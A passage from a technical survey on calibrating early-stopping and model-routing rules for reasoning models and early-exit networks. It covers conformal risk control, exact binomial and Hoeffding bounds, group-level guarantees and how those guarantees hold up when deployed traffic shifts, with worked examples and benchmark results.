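where B is the token budget, l and u are the lowest and highest values of the curve, s sets its midpoint and c its steepness. Suppose that B is 10,000 tokens, s is 0.5, l is 0, u is 0.9 and c is 0.001. The model then needs a confidence of only 0.04 to continue after 2,000 tokens, but 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. If its confidence stays at 0.3, the system gives up after about 4,300 tokens.

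Each threshold has its own loss. The upper loss is 1 if the chain stops at the upper threshold with a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. When the system gives up, the lower loss is the share of the remaining checks, including the current one, at which the provisional answer is correct. For example, if the system gives up with seven checks left and the answer would have been correct at four of them, the loss is 4/7.

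The lower loss can be small even when giving up makes the model miss a correct answer. If the model gives up with 50 checks remaining and would have found the correct answer only at the last one, the loss is 0.02. A 5% bound on this loss therefore does not limit the drop in accuracy to five percentage points. An operator who wants that limit has to use lost-correct risk.

Wang and colleagues set the upper threshold first and then the steepness of the lower curve. They warn that the lower threshold could break the bound on the upper risk by abandoning mostly solvable questions. This is true if the risk is the error rate among answered questions, but they average the upper loss over all questions. The lower threshold can only prevent some chains from reaching the upper one, so the bound still holds.

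The benefit of adding the lower threshold depended on what share of the questions the model could solve. The researchers mixed questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, with graduate-level science questions. When three quarters were solvable, the upper threshold alone achieved most of the savings. When half or more were unsolvable, many chains used the full budget under the upper threshold alone, and adding the lower one saved tokens at similar accuracy.

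### Small validation sets and several signals

In the experiment with 50 AIME validation questions, the naive rule was least reliable for the lower threshold. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the curve's flexibility, which lets it fit noise more easily. With the corrected rule, the average test risk plus one standard deviation stayed within the target.

The correction is the simple Hoeffding margin. With 50 questions and a failure probability of 5%, the margin is 17.3 percentage points, so the rule can't certify any early stopping for a target below 17.3%. With eight questions, the smallest number tested, the margin is 43 points. If a threshold produced no errors on 50 questions, the exact binomial test could certify it for any target of at least 5.8%. That test works for the upper loss but not for the lower one, which isn't binary.

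The method then compares several signals on the same validation questions and picks the most efficient setting that passes. For Qwen3-8B on the AIME, the four signals were the confidence in the provisional answer, the entropy signal, a classifier that reads the internal state, and the number of tokens used so far. According to the appendix, the margin is valid only for a candidate fixed in advance, and a union bound over all signals and thresholds would strengthen it. The experiments did not use a union bound, so the published rule does not correct for the number of signals tried.

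For the upper threshold, the looseness of the Hoeffding bound probably makes up for this. With 50 questions and a right-or-wrong loss, a threshold whose true risk is just above the target passes the Hoeffding test at most about 1% of the time, whatever the target. If the search for each of the four signals stopped at the first threshold that failed the test, the probability that any search chose a threshold with risk above the target would be at most about 4%. The exact binomial test is tighter, so an operator who switched to it would have to divide δ among the signals.

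The lower threshold is harder to justify. Wang and colleagues assume that its risk is monotone in the steepness c, but curves with different values of c cross at the midpoint. A steeper curve is more lenient before that point and stricter after it, so neither the smallest nor the largest c is clearly the most cautious. The algorithm also keeps every setting that passes, even those that come after a failure. An operator could fix this by testing the values of c in a predetermined order and stopping at the first failure.

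No signal was the most efficient at every risk level. On the AIME, the combined method consistently chose the classifier that reads the model's internal state. But this classifier's training data came from AIME questions from 1983 to 2024, and the evaluation used questions from 1983 to 2025. Most of the evaluation questions were therefore probably in the training data, and the classifier's advantage may not carry over to new questions.

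The quality of the signal also affects how finely an operator can set the risk. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, all models controlled the risk on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. A model that stated its own confidence used only a few distinct values, so its accuracy moved in steps as the target changed. A model trained to give more informative confidence followed the target more smoothly and used fewer tokens at similar accuracy.

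### Is an adaptive rule better than a fixed budget?

Most studies of early stopping measure savings against full reasoning. Dong and colleagues also compare against a simpler baseline that cuts off every reasoning chain after the same number of tokens. This static budget needs no confidence signal, and the same test can certify it.

Their learned rule is a logistic regression with eight inputs, including the confidence in the current answer, how long that answer has stayed the same, and how often the model has written words such as "wait". They tested four open-weight models on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500, and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects). They also tested one model on AQuA (multiple-choice arithmetic problems) and two on the graduate-level GPQA-Diamond, making 15 model-benchmark pairs. They randomly split each question set into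 calibration and test halves 50 times. The risk target for lost-correct answers and the failure probability were both 5%.

| Task and model | Saved by static budget | Saved by learned rule | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% | +17.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% | +14.6 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% | +11.5 |
| MATH-500, R1-Llama-8B | 21.2% | 14.9% | −6.2 |
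| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% | −14.3 |
| **Average of all 15** | **20.5%** | **22.7%** | **+2.2** |

The learned rule saved more in seven combinations, and the static budget, which is the same for every question, saved more in eight. Both met the same risk limit. The statistical guarantee therefore shows that a rule is safe enough, but not that an adaptive rule saves more than a static budget.

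Rules based on a single signal did worse. The researchers tested four, including confidence and the stability of the answer, and certified them together, dividing δ among them. The best of the four saved less than the static budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. A signal that is sometimes high when the answer is wrong needs a very strict threshold to meet a 5% target, so it stops few chains early.

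The static budget did well on MMLU-Pro because the models got many questions wrong even with full reasoning (18% to 41%, depending on the model). Stopping early on these questions cannot add to the lost-correct risk, and the budget cuts every long chain among them. With Qwen3-32B, they accounted for 13.6 points of the budget's savings but only 8.0 points of the learned rule's. These are also the questions that Wang and colleagues want their lower threshold to abandon. The static budget would probably do worse if the operator instead controlled Wang and colleagues' upper loss, which counts every wrong early answer.

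On GPQA-Diamond, the token budget had to be large because some correct answers came late. For one in ten of the questions that the models eventually answered correctly, the answer settled only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. The learned rule could let these questions run longer and still stop others early.

The learned rule's savings also depend on what it is trained to predict. It was trained to recognise when stopping is safe, which includes cases where full reasoning would also give a wrong answer. A version trained to predict whether the current answer was correct saved 4 to 10 points less on the two mathematics benchmarks with the Qwen3 models, and it fell further behind the static budget on MMLU-Pro.

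Which rule does better on a task can depend on the risk target the operator sets. In eight of the 15 combinations, the better rule changed at least once as the target rose from 5% to 20%. On GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-32B, the learned rule went from 14.6 points ahead to 3.6 points behind.

Frequent checks become expensive if an interface charges for resending the earlier reasoning with every request for a provisional answer. Assuming each resent token costs a quarter as much as a generated one, the learned rule with 14 checkpoints saved nothing on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, while the static budget still saved 23.6%. The operator can reduce this cost by checking less often.

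Another approach is to certify both kinds of rule, splitting δ between them, and deploy whichever uses less compute. This saved 23.7% on average, slightly more than using either rule everywhere, and avoided most of the cases in which one of them did badly.

When the researchers served Qwen3-8B on their own hardware, the average response time fell in proportion to the number of generated tokens. The budget was especially good at shortening the slowest responses. On MMLU-Pro, 90% of requests finished within 48 seconds under the budget, 63 seconds under the learned rule and 139 seconds with full reasoning.

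### What the guarantee cost in practice

The choice of statistical test affected the savings more than the choice between the two kinds of rule. Dong and colleagues repeated the certification of the learned rule with other tests, with these average savings:

| Test | 5% risk target | 20% risk target |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial, thresholds tested in order | 22.7% | 59.2% |
| Exact binomial, union bound over thresholds | 13.8% | 52.9% |
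| Hoeffding, thresholds tested in order | 0.9% | 53.4% |
| Hoeffding, union bound over thresholds | 0.0% | 42.6% |

Hoeffding's inequality needs at least 600 calibration questions to certify anything at a 5% target, and only the four GSM8K combinations had that many. At a 20% target it needs only 38, and the choice of test matters much less.

The measured test risk exceeded the 5% target in only 3.6% of cases across all rules, combinations and splits, and in at most 10% of the splits for any one rule and combination. A few violations are normal with finite test sets, even if the true risk is below the target.

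A loss in accuracy can be noticeable even when it stays within the limit. On GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, the learned rule halved the number of tokens but lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 93.9%. This drop was within the five-percentage-point limit, but it nearly doubled the share of wrong answers, from 3.2% to 6.1%.

Retraining the model may save more tokens than any stopping rule. AdaptThink, a seven-billion-parameter model retrained to skip unnecessary reasoning, used 56% fewer tokens on MATH-500 than the original model, with slightly higher accuracy. The best certified rule saved 25% on the original model. But AdaptThink has no risk bound, and on MMLU-Pro its lost-correct risk relative to the original model was 9.5%, above the 5% limit set for the certified rules.

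### Conformal risk control on reasoning traces

None of the four studies uses conformal risk control to decide when to stop. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* does apply it to reasoning models, but to decide whether to submit an answer or withhold it. The system makes this decision after it has cut the reasoning off near a fixed limit of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and prompted the model for an answer, so calibration saves no computation.

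The system scores each answer by averaging the surprisal of the tenth of tokens in the final explanation and answer with the highest surprisal, meaning those to which the model gave the lowest probability. It submits only answers that score below a cutoff. The loss is 1 if the system submits a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Lowering the cutoff never increases this loss, and withholding every answer reduces it to zero, so the method meets the conditions of conformal risk control without modification.

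With 300 calibration problems and a target of 6.5%, the rule allows up to 18 wrong submissions on those problems, and the expected risk is at most 19/301, or 6.31%. Over 2,000 random splits of a set of olympiad problems, Qwen3-8B submitted wrong answers to an average of 6.31% of problems. On another set of competition problems, the average was 6.41%. Single calibrations were less reliable, with 28 of 36 settings meeting their target, as expected when the guarantee applies only to the average.

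The model had to withhold many correct answers to achieve this. In one test on the olympiad problems with the shorter limit, calibration reduced the share of problems it answered correctly from 29.3% to 16.7% and the share it answered wrongly from 30.3% to 5.8%.

These percentages are shares of all problems. About a quarter of the submitted answers were still wrong. The researchers also used Learn-then-Test to bound the error rate among submitted answers, a stricter measure, with high probability. On the olympiad problems, the method could certify only three of 72 combinations of settings and targets, all at a target of 30%.

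Conformal risk control could also set the two-exit switch in *PAC Reasoning*, because its lost-correct loss is monotone. With 300 calibration problems and a 3% target, it would allow eight lost problems, compared with three under the exact binomial test at a 5% failure probability. In chains with many checkpoints, a correct answer can appear, disappear and return, so the operator would first have to make the losses monotone or adjust the target.

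## Does a guarantee on the average protect particular kinds of input?

A bound on the average loss can still allow a much higher loss on a particular kind of input. Suppose an early-exit system handles 1,000 requests, 60 of which are about contracts. Its lost-correct risk is 5%, so stopping early loses 50 answers that the full computation would have got right. All 50 could be among the 60 contract requests.

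| Requests | Number | Stopped early | Answers lost | Lost, as share of requests | Lost, as share of early exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About contracts | 60 | 40 | 24 | 40% | 60% |
| All others | 940 | 160 | 26 | 2.8% | 16% |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **200** | **50** | **5%** | **25%** |

An operator might want to limit any of three error rates. The overall risk is 5% because it includes the 800 requests that ran to the end and so could not incur any loss. The risk given an early exit is 25%, and the risk within the group of contract requests is 40%. Statisticians call the first a marginal risk and the other two conditional risks. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions can be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25.

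Only early exits can add to the lost-correct risk, so

risk given an early exit = overall risk / share of inputs that exit early.

With an overall risk of 5%, the average loss on early answers is 6.25% if the system stops early on 80% of inputs, but 25% if it stops early on 20%.

### Error among the inputs that exit early

Conformal risk control does not directly apply to the error rate among early exits, because the numerator and denominator of this rate both change with λ. Suppose 200 inputs exit early and 10 of them get wrong answers, an error rate of 5%. The operator then raises λ, and 120 of these inputs now continue to deeper layers, 118 that had right answers and two that had wrong ones. Eight of the remaining 80 early exits are wrong, so the error rate has doubled to 10% even though the threshold is stricter.

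In his 2026 paper on non-monotone losses, Angelopoulos turns the ratio into an ordinary average. He does this for selective classification, in which a model either answers or abstains. In a network with one early exit, abstaining corresponds to continuing to the end. Each input then has a loss of

- 1 if it exits early with a wrong answer,
- 0 if it exits early with a right answer,
- α if it continues.

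The average of this loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among early exits is at most α. But the loss is not monotone, because it rises from 0 to α when a higher threshold makes the model continue on an input it would have answered correctly at the early exit.

The guarantee therefore depends on how stable the chosen threshold is. Sort the examples by confidence, and let K be the largest number of places that the threshold moves when one example is removed. Angelopoulos proves that the average loss exceeds α by at most

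β = 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1).

K is small if the error rate moves quickly past the target as less confident examples exit early, and large if it stays near the target. With 1,000 examples, a 10% target and an average K of 5, β is 0.9 percentage points.

Recovering the error rate among early exits requires dividing β by the share of inputs that exit early. If only 20% do, an excess of 0.9 points becomes 4.5 points. The paper's corollary leaves out this division, so its bound is too optimistic for systems that rarely stop early.

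Angelopoulos tested the rule on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a required accuracy of 90% among answered images. He estimated β directly by resampling, at 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% with the uncorrected rule and just above 90% with the corrected one. Learn-then-Test with a 10% failure probability was much more conservative, and its results varied more.

### The high-probability route

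A high-probability guarantee is simpler for this ratio. At a fixed threshold, the examples that exit early are independent draws from all inputs that would exit early, so the operator can apply the exact binomial bound to those examples alone. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used this approach for image classifiers that may abstain. They found the threshold by binary search, which takes 15 steps for 25,000 images, and split the allowed failure probability equally among the steps.

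| Images and network | Target error | Measured error on answered test images | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.1% | 45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 4.7% | 49% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, right label among top five | 2% | 1.9% | 59% |

The measured error was below the computed bound in all their settings. However, the bounds do not support the stated confidence of 99.9%. In the last row, the network answered about 14,800 calibration images and got about 269 wrong. If its true error were exactly 2%, it would make that few errors about 5% of the time, not 0.1%. An exact bound at the stated confidence, with the division by 15, would be about 2.3%.

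A second problem is that each threshold the search tests depends on the earlier results, so the correction should cover every threshold the search could reach, not only the 15 it visits. An operator can avoid this problem by fixing a grid of thresholds in advance and using a Bonferroni correction.

Fixed-sequence testing also works, but the most cautious threshold is a bad starting point because very few inputs exit early there. At a 5% target with a 5% failure probability, a threshold needs at least 59 early exits to pass. The operator should use separate data to find a starting threshold with enough early exits.

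### Calibrating each exit separately

*SAFE-KD* trains the early exits of a multi-exit image network to imitate a stronger teacher network, then gives each exit its own threshold. According to its theorem, conformal risk control keeps the error rate among the inputs that each exit accepts within the target, up to a term of order 1/n. But the theorem relies on the original conformal result, which requires a monotone loss. That result does not cover this error rate, because it is a ratio that need not be monotone in the threshold.

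The paper also describes the guarantee as a limit on how often the probability of the correct class falls below a calibrated cutoff. Conformal prediction can prove this, but the limit gives little information about errors. Suppose the correct class has a probability above the cutoff on 95% of inputs. The highest class probability is at least as high, so if the cutoff were the exit threshold, at least 95% of inputs would exit. If the model is right on only 70% of inputs at that exit, at least a quarter of all inputs would exit with a wrong answer. The experiments probably used a stricter rule, since many inputs continued to deeper layers.

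*SAFE-KD* calibrates every exit on all calibration inputs, but in use a later exit receives only the inputs that earlier exits passed on. Even if each exit's calibration were valid, a later exit could therefore exceed its target error rate on the inputs it answers. For example, exit 2 might accept 800 calibration inputs and get 40 wrong, which meets a 5% target. If exit 1 has already answered 600 of those 800, and exit 2 would have got only 10 of the 600 wrong, exit 2 answers the other 200 and gets 30 wrong, an error rate of 15%.

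Habib and Shihab describe an extreme case for networks that return sets of labels. Each exit's set misses the right label on a different 5% of inputs and is small enough to stop the network only on those inputs. Three such exits miss the right label on 15% of inputs in total.

On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50 and a 5% target, *SAFE-KD* reports an observed risk of 4.8% at an average depth of 59% of the full network. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 gave a risk of 6.8% at 72% depth, and an entropy rule gave 7.5% at 65%. The main comparison lists one risk for each policy rather than for each exit, so it is weak evidence for a guarantee at every exit. The whole system still misclassified 17.7% of images, because a limit on errors at early exits does not cover inputs that run through the full network.

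### Control by stopping time

A guarantee can also cover all the inputs that have stopped by a given time. In *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control*, Ringel, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study classifiers that receive an input piece by piece, such as a language model that reads a document a few sentences at a time and stops when it can answer a question. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every time t by which any input has stopped, the lost-correct risk among the inputs stopped by then is at most α. When t is the last step before the end, this is the risk given an early exit.

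Their method gives each time step its own threshold and splits the calibration data in two. On the first half, it goes through the steps in order and, at each one, picks the lowest threshold that keeps the measured risk among inputs stopped so far within α. On the second half, it tests these thresholds in reverse order, starting with a rule that can stop only at the last step, then one that can stop at either of the last two, and so on. Each rule has to pass a binomial test for every possible t, and the search ends at the first failure. This order tests the earliest stops, which usually have the fewest examples, last.

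Ringel and colleagues compared this with a single threshold that controls only the overall risk, using a 10% target and a 1% failure probability. The table gives averages over 100 random splits of five public time-series datasets.

| Dataset | Risk in earliest 20% of stops, single threshold | Same, control by time | Share of sequence read, single threshold | Same, control by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
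| Tiselac | 8.1% | 6.4% | 21% | 22% |
| ElectricDevices | 11.7% | 3.0% | 47% | 55% |
| PenDigits | 8.6% | 4.9% | 45% | 57% |
| Crop | 17.1% | 5.7% | 58% | 45% |
| WalkingSittingStanding | 0.4% | 3.3% | 13% | 6% |

Both methods kept the average overall risk below 10%. With the single threshold, risk among the earliest stops exceeded 10% on two of the five datasets, so an overall guarantee sometimes hides a high risk for these inputs, but not always. Control by time was faster on two datasets despite its stronger guarantee, probably because it can use a different threshold at each step. The comparison therefore does not isolate the guarantee's effect on speed.

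The tradeoff was clearer in a test of reading comprehension, with 3,073 calibration questions about long texts. With the single threshold, the model read 48% of the text on average, but the risk among early stops tended to be above 10%. Control by time kept that risk within the target, but the model read 83% of the text.

Errors can still concentrate at one late step. If 1,000 inputs stop at step 1 with a risk of 2%, and 100 stop at step 2 with a risk of 50%, the risk among all inputs that stop at or before step 2 is only 6.4%.

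### Groups named in advance

If the operator can name the groups that need protection, the simplest method is to calibrate each one separately. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* applies this to switching between a fast model and a thinking model. Its method, Group PAC reasoning, runs the original calibration procedure on each group's examples to set a separate threshold for that group. The groups were school subjects in MATH-500 (300 calibration questions in total), puzzle sizes in ZebraLogic (500) and scientific fields in GPQA (224).

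The excess in the next table is the sum, over all groups, of the percentage points by which each group's average loss exceeded the target. The loss is lost-correct, and the uncertainty score comes from the fast model's token probabilities.

| Task | Target | Excess, one threshold | Excess, group thresholds | Tokens saved, one threshold | Tokens saved, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5% | 1.0 | 0 | 57% | 43% |
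| ZebraLogic | 8% | 10.3 | 0 | 28% | 11% |
| GPQA | 15% | 0.3 | 0 | 9% | 14% |

On ZebraLogic, the single threshold had an overall loss of 6.0%, well within the target, while the largest puzzles had a much higher loss. Protecting every group eliminated more than half of the savings. But with a trained router as the uncertainty score, group thresholds removed an excess of 8.8 points and savings barely changed, at about 34%. For data without group labels, a variant that clusters the uncertainty scores into groups also brought the excess to zero.

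An excess of zero does not show that the high-probability guarantee held, because the researchers averaged each group's loss over 100 repetitions before comparing it with the target. The guarantee also applies to each group separately, so with seven independent groups and a 5% failure probability for each, the chance that at least one exceeds its target can be as high as 30%.

Small groups make the procedure's normal approximation unreliable. MATH-500 has seven subjects, so the 300 calibration problems average about 43 per subject. The procedure runs the thinking model on about 27 of these, chosen at random. If a subject's true risk is just above 5%, this sample contains no lost answers in about a quarter of calibrations. The upper bound is then zero, and the procedure accepts an unsafe threshold. With 43 problems, an exact binomial test could not certify any use of the fast model at the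 5% target, so part of the reported savings on MATH-500 comes from the approximation.

The paper also proves that grouping never reduces the use of the fast model, but only for a partition chosen to maximise that use. The result need not hold for the groups an operator wants to protect. Suppose the fast model fails on every input in a group that makes up 5% of traffic and on no other inputs. A 5% limit on the overall risk allows the fast model everywhere, while a 5% limit within each group requires the thinking model for the group where the fast model fails.

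### Why no guarantee covers every single input

Ideally, the limit would hold for each input separately, but no useful method can achieve this without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate a result of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman for numerical predictions. If a method guarantees coverage at every input for every distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input, unless individual inputs have a positive probability of recurring. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) traces an earlier form of the result to 2005.

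This is because a calibration set contains no information about the error at an input it does not include. Two possible worlds could differ only in the correct answer to a prompt outside the calibration set. The fast model gives the same answer with the same confidence in both, but in the second world that answer is wrong and the thinking model's is right. The calibration data are the same in both worlds, so the calibrated rule treats the prompt the same way. To be safe in the second world, the rule has to use the thinking model with probability at least 1 − δ. This applies to every unseen prompt, so the rule saves almost no compute.

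*A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing* (Zeng and Jing, 2025) states the corresponding result for routing: at almost every prompt where the fast model's loss is too high, a valid rule may use the fast model with probability at most δ. The theorem restricts only these prompts, but the rule cannot identify them, so the savings disappear. An operator can do better by assuming that similar prompts have similar error rates, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

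One might instead ask for protection of every group above a certain size, including groups that nobody has named. For a loss that is never negative, a strict overall target achieves this. A group that makes up a share s of the inputs contributes at least s times its own risk to the overall risk, so

risk within the group ≤ overall risk / s.

To keep the risk within 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of traffic, the operator needs an overall risk of at most 0.5%. Conformal risk control needs at least 199 calibration inputs for that target, and the exact binomial test needs 598 at a 5% failure probability. Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction intervals, no distribution-free method that protects all such groups can do substantially better than this approach.

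Protecting a limited list of groups is easier, even if the groups overlap. Zeng and Jing compute a threshold for every group and give each prompt the most cautious threshold of its groups. With only two models to choose from, more caution cannot raise the lost-correct loss, so each group keeps its protection. Their guarantee covers all sufficiently large groups at once, but its margin contains unspecified constants. An operator with a finite list of groups can instead use exact binomial tests and divide δ among the groups.

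### How many examples a group needs

The minimum calibration sizes from earlier now apply to each group separately. The next table is for a 5% target, a 5% failure probability for the binomial tests, and a group that makes up 5% of traffic.

| Guarantee | Minimum examples from the group | Expected total if sampled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control, for this group on average | 19 | 380 |
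| Exact binomial test, for this group | 59 | 1,180 |
| Exact binomial tests, for 20 groups at once | 117 | 2,340 |

A random sample of 1,180 has about an even chance of including the 59 examples needed from the group. A sample of about 1,450 raises that chance to 95%.

These minimums suffice only if the group loses no answers. With 400 examples from the group, a threshold with a true risk of 2.5% passes the binomial test about 79% of the time. If the guarantee must hold for all 20 groups at once, a similar chance of passing requires about 820 examples per group, or more than 16,000 in a random sample. The test also requires running the full model on these examples, and *PAC Reasoning* does not subtract that compute from its reported savings.

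A group's guarantee requires only independent draws from within that group, so the operator can sample rare groups directly, which takes fewer draws than sampling from all inputs. If a group is too small to sample this way, the operator can merge it with a similar one before looking at the calibration losses, or run the full model on its inputs.

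## What remains of the guarantee when the deployed traffic changes?

The early-exit system in the contracts example lost 40% of its answers about contracts and 2.8% of all others. With contracts at 6% of traffic, its overall risk was 5%. If contracts grow to 30% of traffic, its risk at the same threshold rises to 13.9%, although the system treats each kind of request as before. This increase doesn't show up in the old calibration set, which still has the old mix of requests.

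Both kinds of guarantee assume that later inputs resemble the calibration inputs. Conformal risk control requires the two to be exchangeable, and high-probability bounds require independent draws from the population that the system will serve. In a live service, this assumption can fail when customers bring new tasks, or the same tasks with longer inputs. A model update changes the losses even if the requests stay the same, and a new prompt or sampling temperature may do so too. Errors can also cluster when requests arrive in correlated bursts, for instance when one customer submits a thousand versions of the same form.

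### Policies moved to another task

Dong and colleagues tested their static token budgets and learned stopping rules under a large change in traffic. They calibrated each policy on one benchmark at a 5% target for lost-correct risk, then used it unchanged on another benchmark with the same model. Across four models, they tested 44 ordered pairs of benchmarks. On the original benchmark, the average risk was at most 3.6%. On the new one, the static budget and the learned rule each exceeded 5% in 18 of the 44 pairs. The highest risk was 50.8% for the static budget and 45.0% for the learned rule.

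The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Calibration task → new task | Average reasoning tokens | Risk, static budget | Risk, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K → MATH-500 | 1,459 → 4,309 | 22.6% | 21.6% |
| GSM8K → GPQA-Diamond | 1,459 → 6,809 | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| MMLU-Pro → MATH-500 | 3,062 → 4,309 | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond → MATH-500 | 6,809 → 4,309 | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| MATH-500 → GSM8K | 4,309 → 1,459 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

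Most of the failures came from moving to a task that needs longer reasoning. In the 22 pairs of this kind, the static budget exceeded the target 17 times and the learned rule 16 times. For nine in ten of the GSM8K questions that Qwen3-8B eventually answered correctly, it had settled on the answer within 768 tokens. Reaching the same share on MATH-500 took 3,336 tokens, so a budget that suits school arithmetic cuts off many competition problems too soon.

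In the other direction, the policies were usually safe but saved fewer tokens than they could have. The static budget saved 6.7% of tokens on average, whereas one calibrated on the new task would have saved 24.3%. The learned rule uses the model's confidence on every question, but it was no more robust than the static budget.

Recalibrating on the new task brought the average risk below 5% in all 44 pairs. The learned rule could keep its old classifier, although retraining the classifier raised average savings from 23.1% to 28.2% with the Qwen3 models. With only 25 or 50 questions from the new task, the procedure could not certify any early stopping. With 200 questions, the static budget saved 19.1% of the tokens, compared with 23.8% when half of the benchmark's questions were used for calibration. Dong and colleagues note that switching benchmarks is a larger change than most drift in real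 traffic.

### Why a bound can survive a shift

Wang and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they moved thresholds between AIME competition problems and GPQA-Diamond science questions. The naive rule greatly exceeded its targets, but the rule with the Hoeffding margin stayed within them.

The size of that margin is probably part of the explanation. With 40 validation questions and a 5% failure probability, it is 19.4 percentage points. A threshold that passes at a 30% target then has a measured risk of at most 10.6%, so its true risk could nearly triple on the new dataset before exceeding the target. Dong and colleagues used the exact binomial test, which left a margin of less than three points in most cases. When they moved from GSM8K to MATH-500, the static budget's risk rose by about 19 points, enough to use up even the larger margin.

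The two studies also count errors differently. Wang and colleagues' upper loss counts only wrong answers given after a confident stop. If harder questions lower the model's confidence, fewer chains reach the upper threshold, and those that continue cannot add to this loss. A token budget, however, stops chains at the same length regardless of difficulty. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on short reasoning chains and tested on long ones, the corrected upper threshold worked for every signal except the token count. The lower threshold also became unreliable, because its curve depends on chain length. A curve fitted to short chains can stop a long one before the model has had time to solve the problem.

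An operator cannot count on a model's confidence to fall when inputs get harder. *SAFE-KD* reports that corrupted images lower the network's confidence and so send more inputs to deeper layers, but it doesn't report whether the risk target held on those images. In *Beyond Greedy Exits*, by contrast, an image-captioning model using thresholds set by Jazbec and colleagues' method sped up from 1.47 to 1.68 times the full model's speed as the images got noisier, which suggests that it exited earlier on worse images.

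### Reweighting the calibration data

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the operator can correct for it without collecting new answers. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the inputs have a new distribution, but the relation between an input and its correct answer is the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues give each input an importance weight,

w(x) = (probability of x in the new traffic) / (probability of x in the calibration population).

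With contracts up from 6% to 30% of traffic, each contract request has a weight of 0.30/0.06 = 5, and every other request has a weight of 0.70/0.94, or about 0.74. For a new input x, the weighted version of conformal risk control then selects the lowest λ that satisfies

( w(X₁)ℓ₁(λ) + … + w(Xₙ)ℓₙ(λ) + w(x)B ) / ( w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x) ) ≤ α.

If all weights are equal, this is the original rule. The proof changes in only one place. Given the n + 1 examples as an unordered collection, the probability that the test example is a particular one is proportional to that example's weight, rather than equal for all of them. The expected loss is therefore the weighted average of the losses, which the rule keeps at or below α.

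Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 inputs, 60 of them about contracts, and the target is 5%. Each contract input has a weight of 5 and each other input a weight of 0.745, so the weights total about 1,000. At the current threshold, the system loses 24 contract answers and 26 others, for a weighted loss of 24 × 5 + 26 × 0.745, or 139.4. For a new contract request, the rule gives (139.4 + 5)/1,005, or 14.4%, and rejects the threshold. A more cautious threshold that loses six contract answers and ten others gives 4.2%, which meets the target.

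The threshold depends on the new input's own weight, so the rule is slightly more cautious on rare kinds of input. An operator who prefers one threshold for all inputs can multiply every loss by its weight and apply the original rule, with B replaced by the largest possible weighted loss, provided the weights have a known upper limit. For a high-probability guarantee, the operator also has to replace the exact binomial test with a method for graded losses, such as the betting bound, because the weighted losses are no longer 0 or 1.

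Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. The usual formula for effective sample size divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. In the example this gives about 495, so the 1,000 weighted inputs estimate the risk about as precisely as 495 inputs from the new traffic would.

In practice, the operator has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from recent requests. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives an input probability p of being recent, the input's estimated weight is p/(1 − p). This method doesn't require correct answers for the inputs, but the guarantee assumes exact weights, and Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the effect of using estimated weights to later research. Weighting also cannot correct for a kind of request that is missing from the calibration set, or for a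 model update that changes the losses on familiar inputs.

### A bound for any kind of shift

Angelopoulos and colleagues also bound the damage when the operator makes no correction. They use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If Zᵢ is calibration example i and Zₙ₊₁ is the test example, the bound on the average loss is

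E[ ℓₙ₊₁(λ̂_CRC) ] ≤ α + B · ( TV(Z₁, Zₙ₊₁) + … + TV(Zₙ, Zₙ₊₁) ).

The sum quickly becomes too large to be useful. If the share of contracts rises from 6% to 6.1%, each distance is 0.001. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the distances add up to 1, so the bound for a 5% target is 105%, although the system's actual risk would rise only from 5% to 5.04%.

A much better bound is available if the calibration inputs are independent draws from one population and later inputs are independent of them. The chosen threshold is then a fixed number as far as the new inputs are concerned, and the average of a loss between 0 and B can differ between two populations by at most B times their distance. This gives

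E[ ℓₙ₊₁(λ̂_CRC) ] ≤ α + B · TV(old population, new population),

or 5.1% in the example. The same term can be added to the target of a high-probability guarantee. If contracts rise to 30% of traffic, the bound is 29%, still about twice the actual risk of 13.9%, because it allows for the possibility that the system loses every additional contract request.

The improved bound is mostly useful for reasoning about small changes, because operators rarely know the distance between the old and new traffic distributions. A classifier trained to tell old requests from new ones can show that the distance is at least a certain size, but its failure doesn't show that the distance is small, since a better classifier might succeed.

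Independence matters here too, although the theorem as printed allows any sequence of examples. Suppose a service alternates between days with only easy requests and days with only hard ones, and the operator calibrates on a random day and deploys the next day. Taken alone, each request is equally likely to be easy or hard, so all the distances are zero. But calibrating on an easy day can set a threshold that fails on every request the next day, which makes the loss 50% when averaged over the choice of calibration day.

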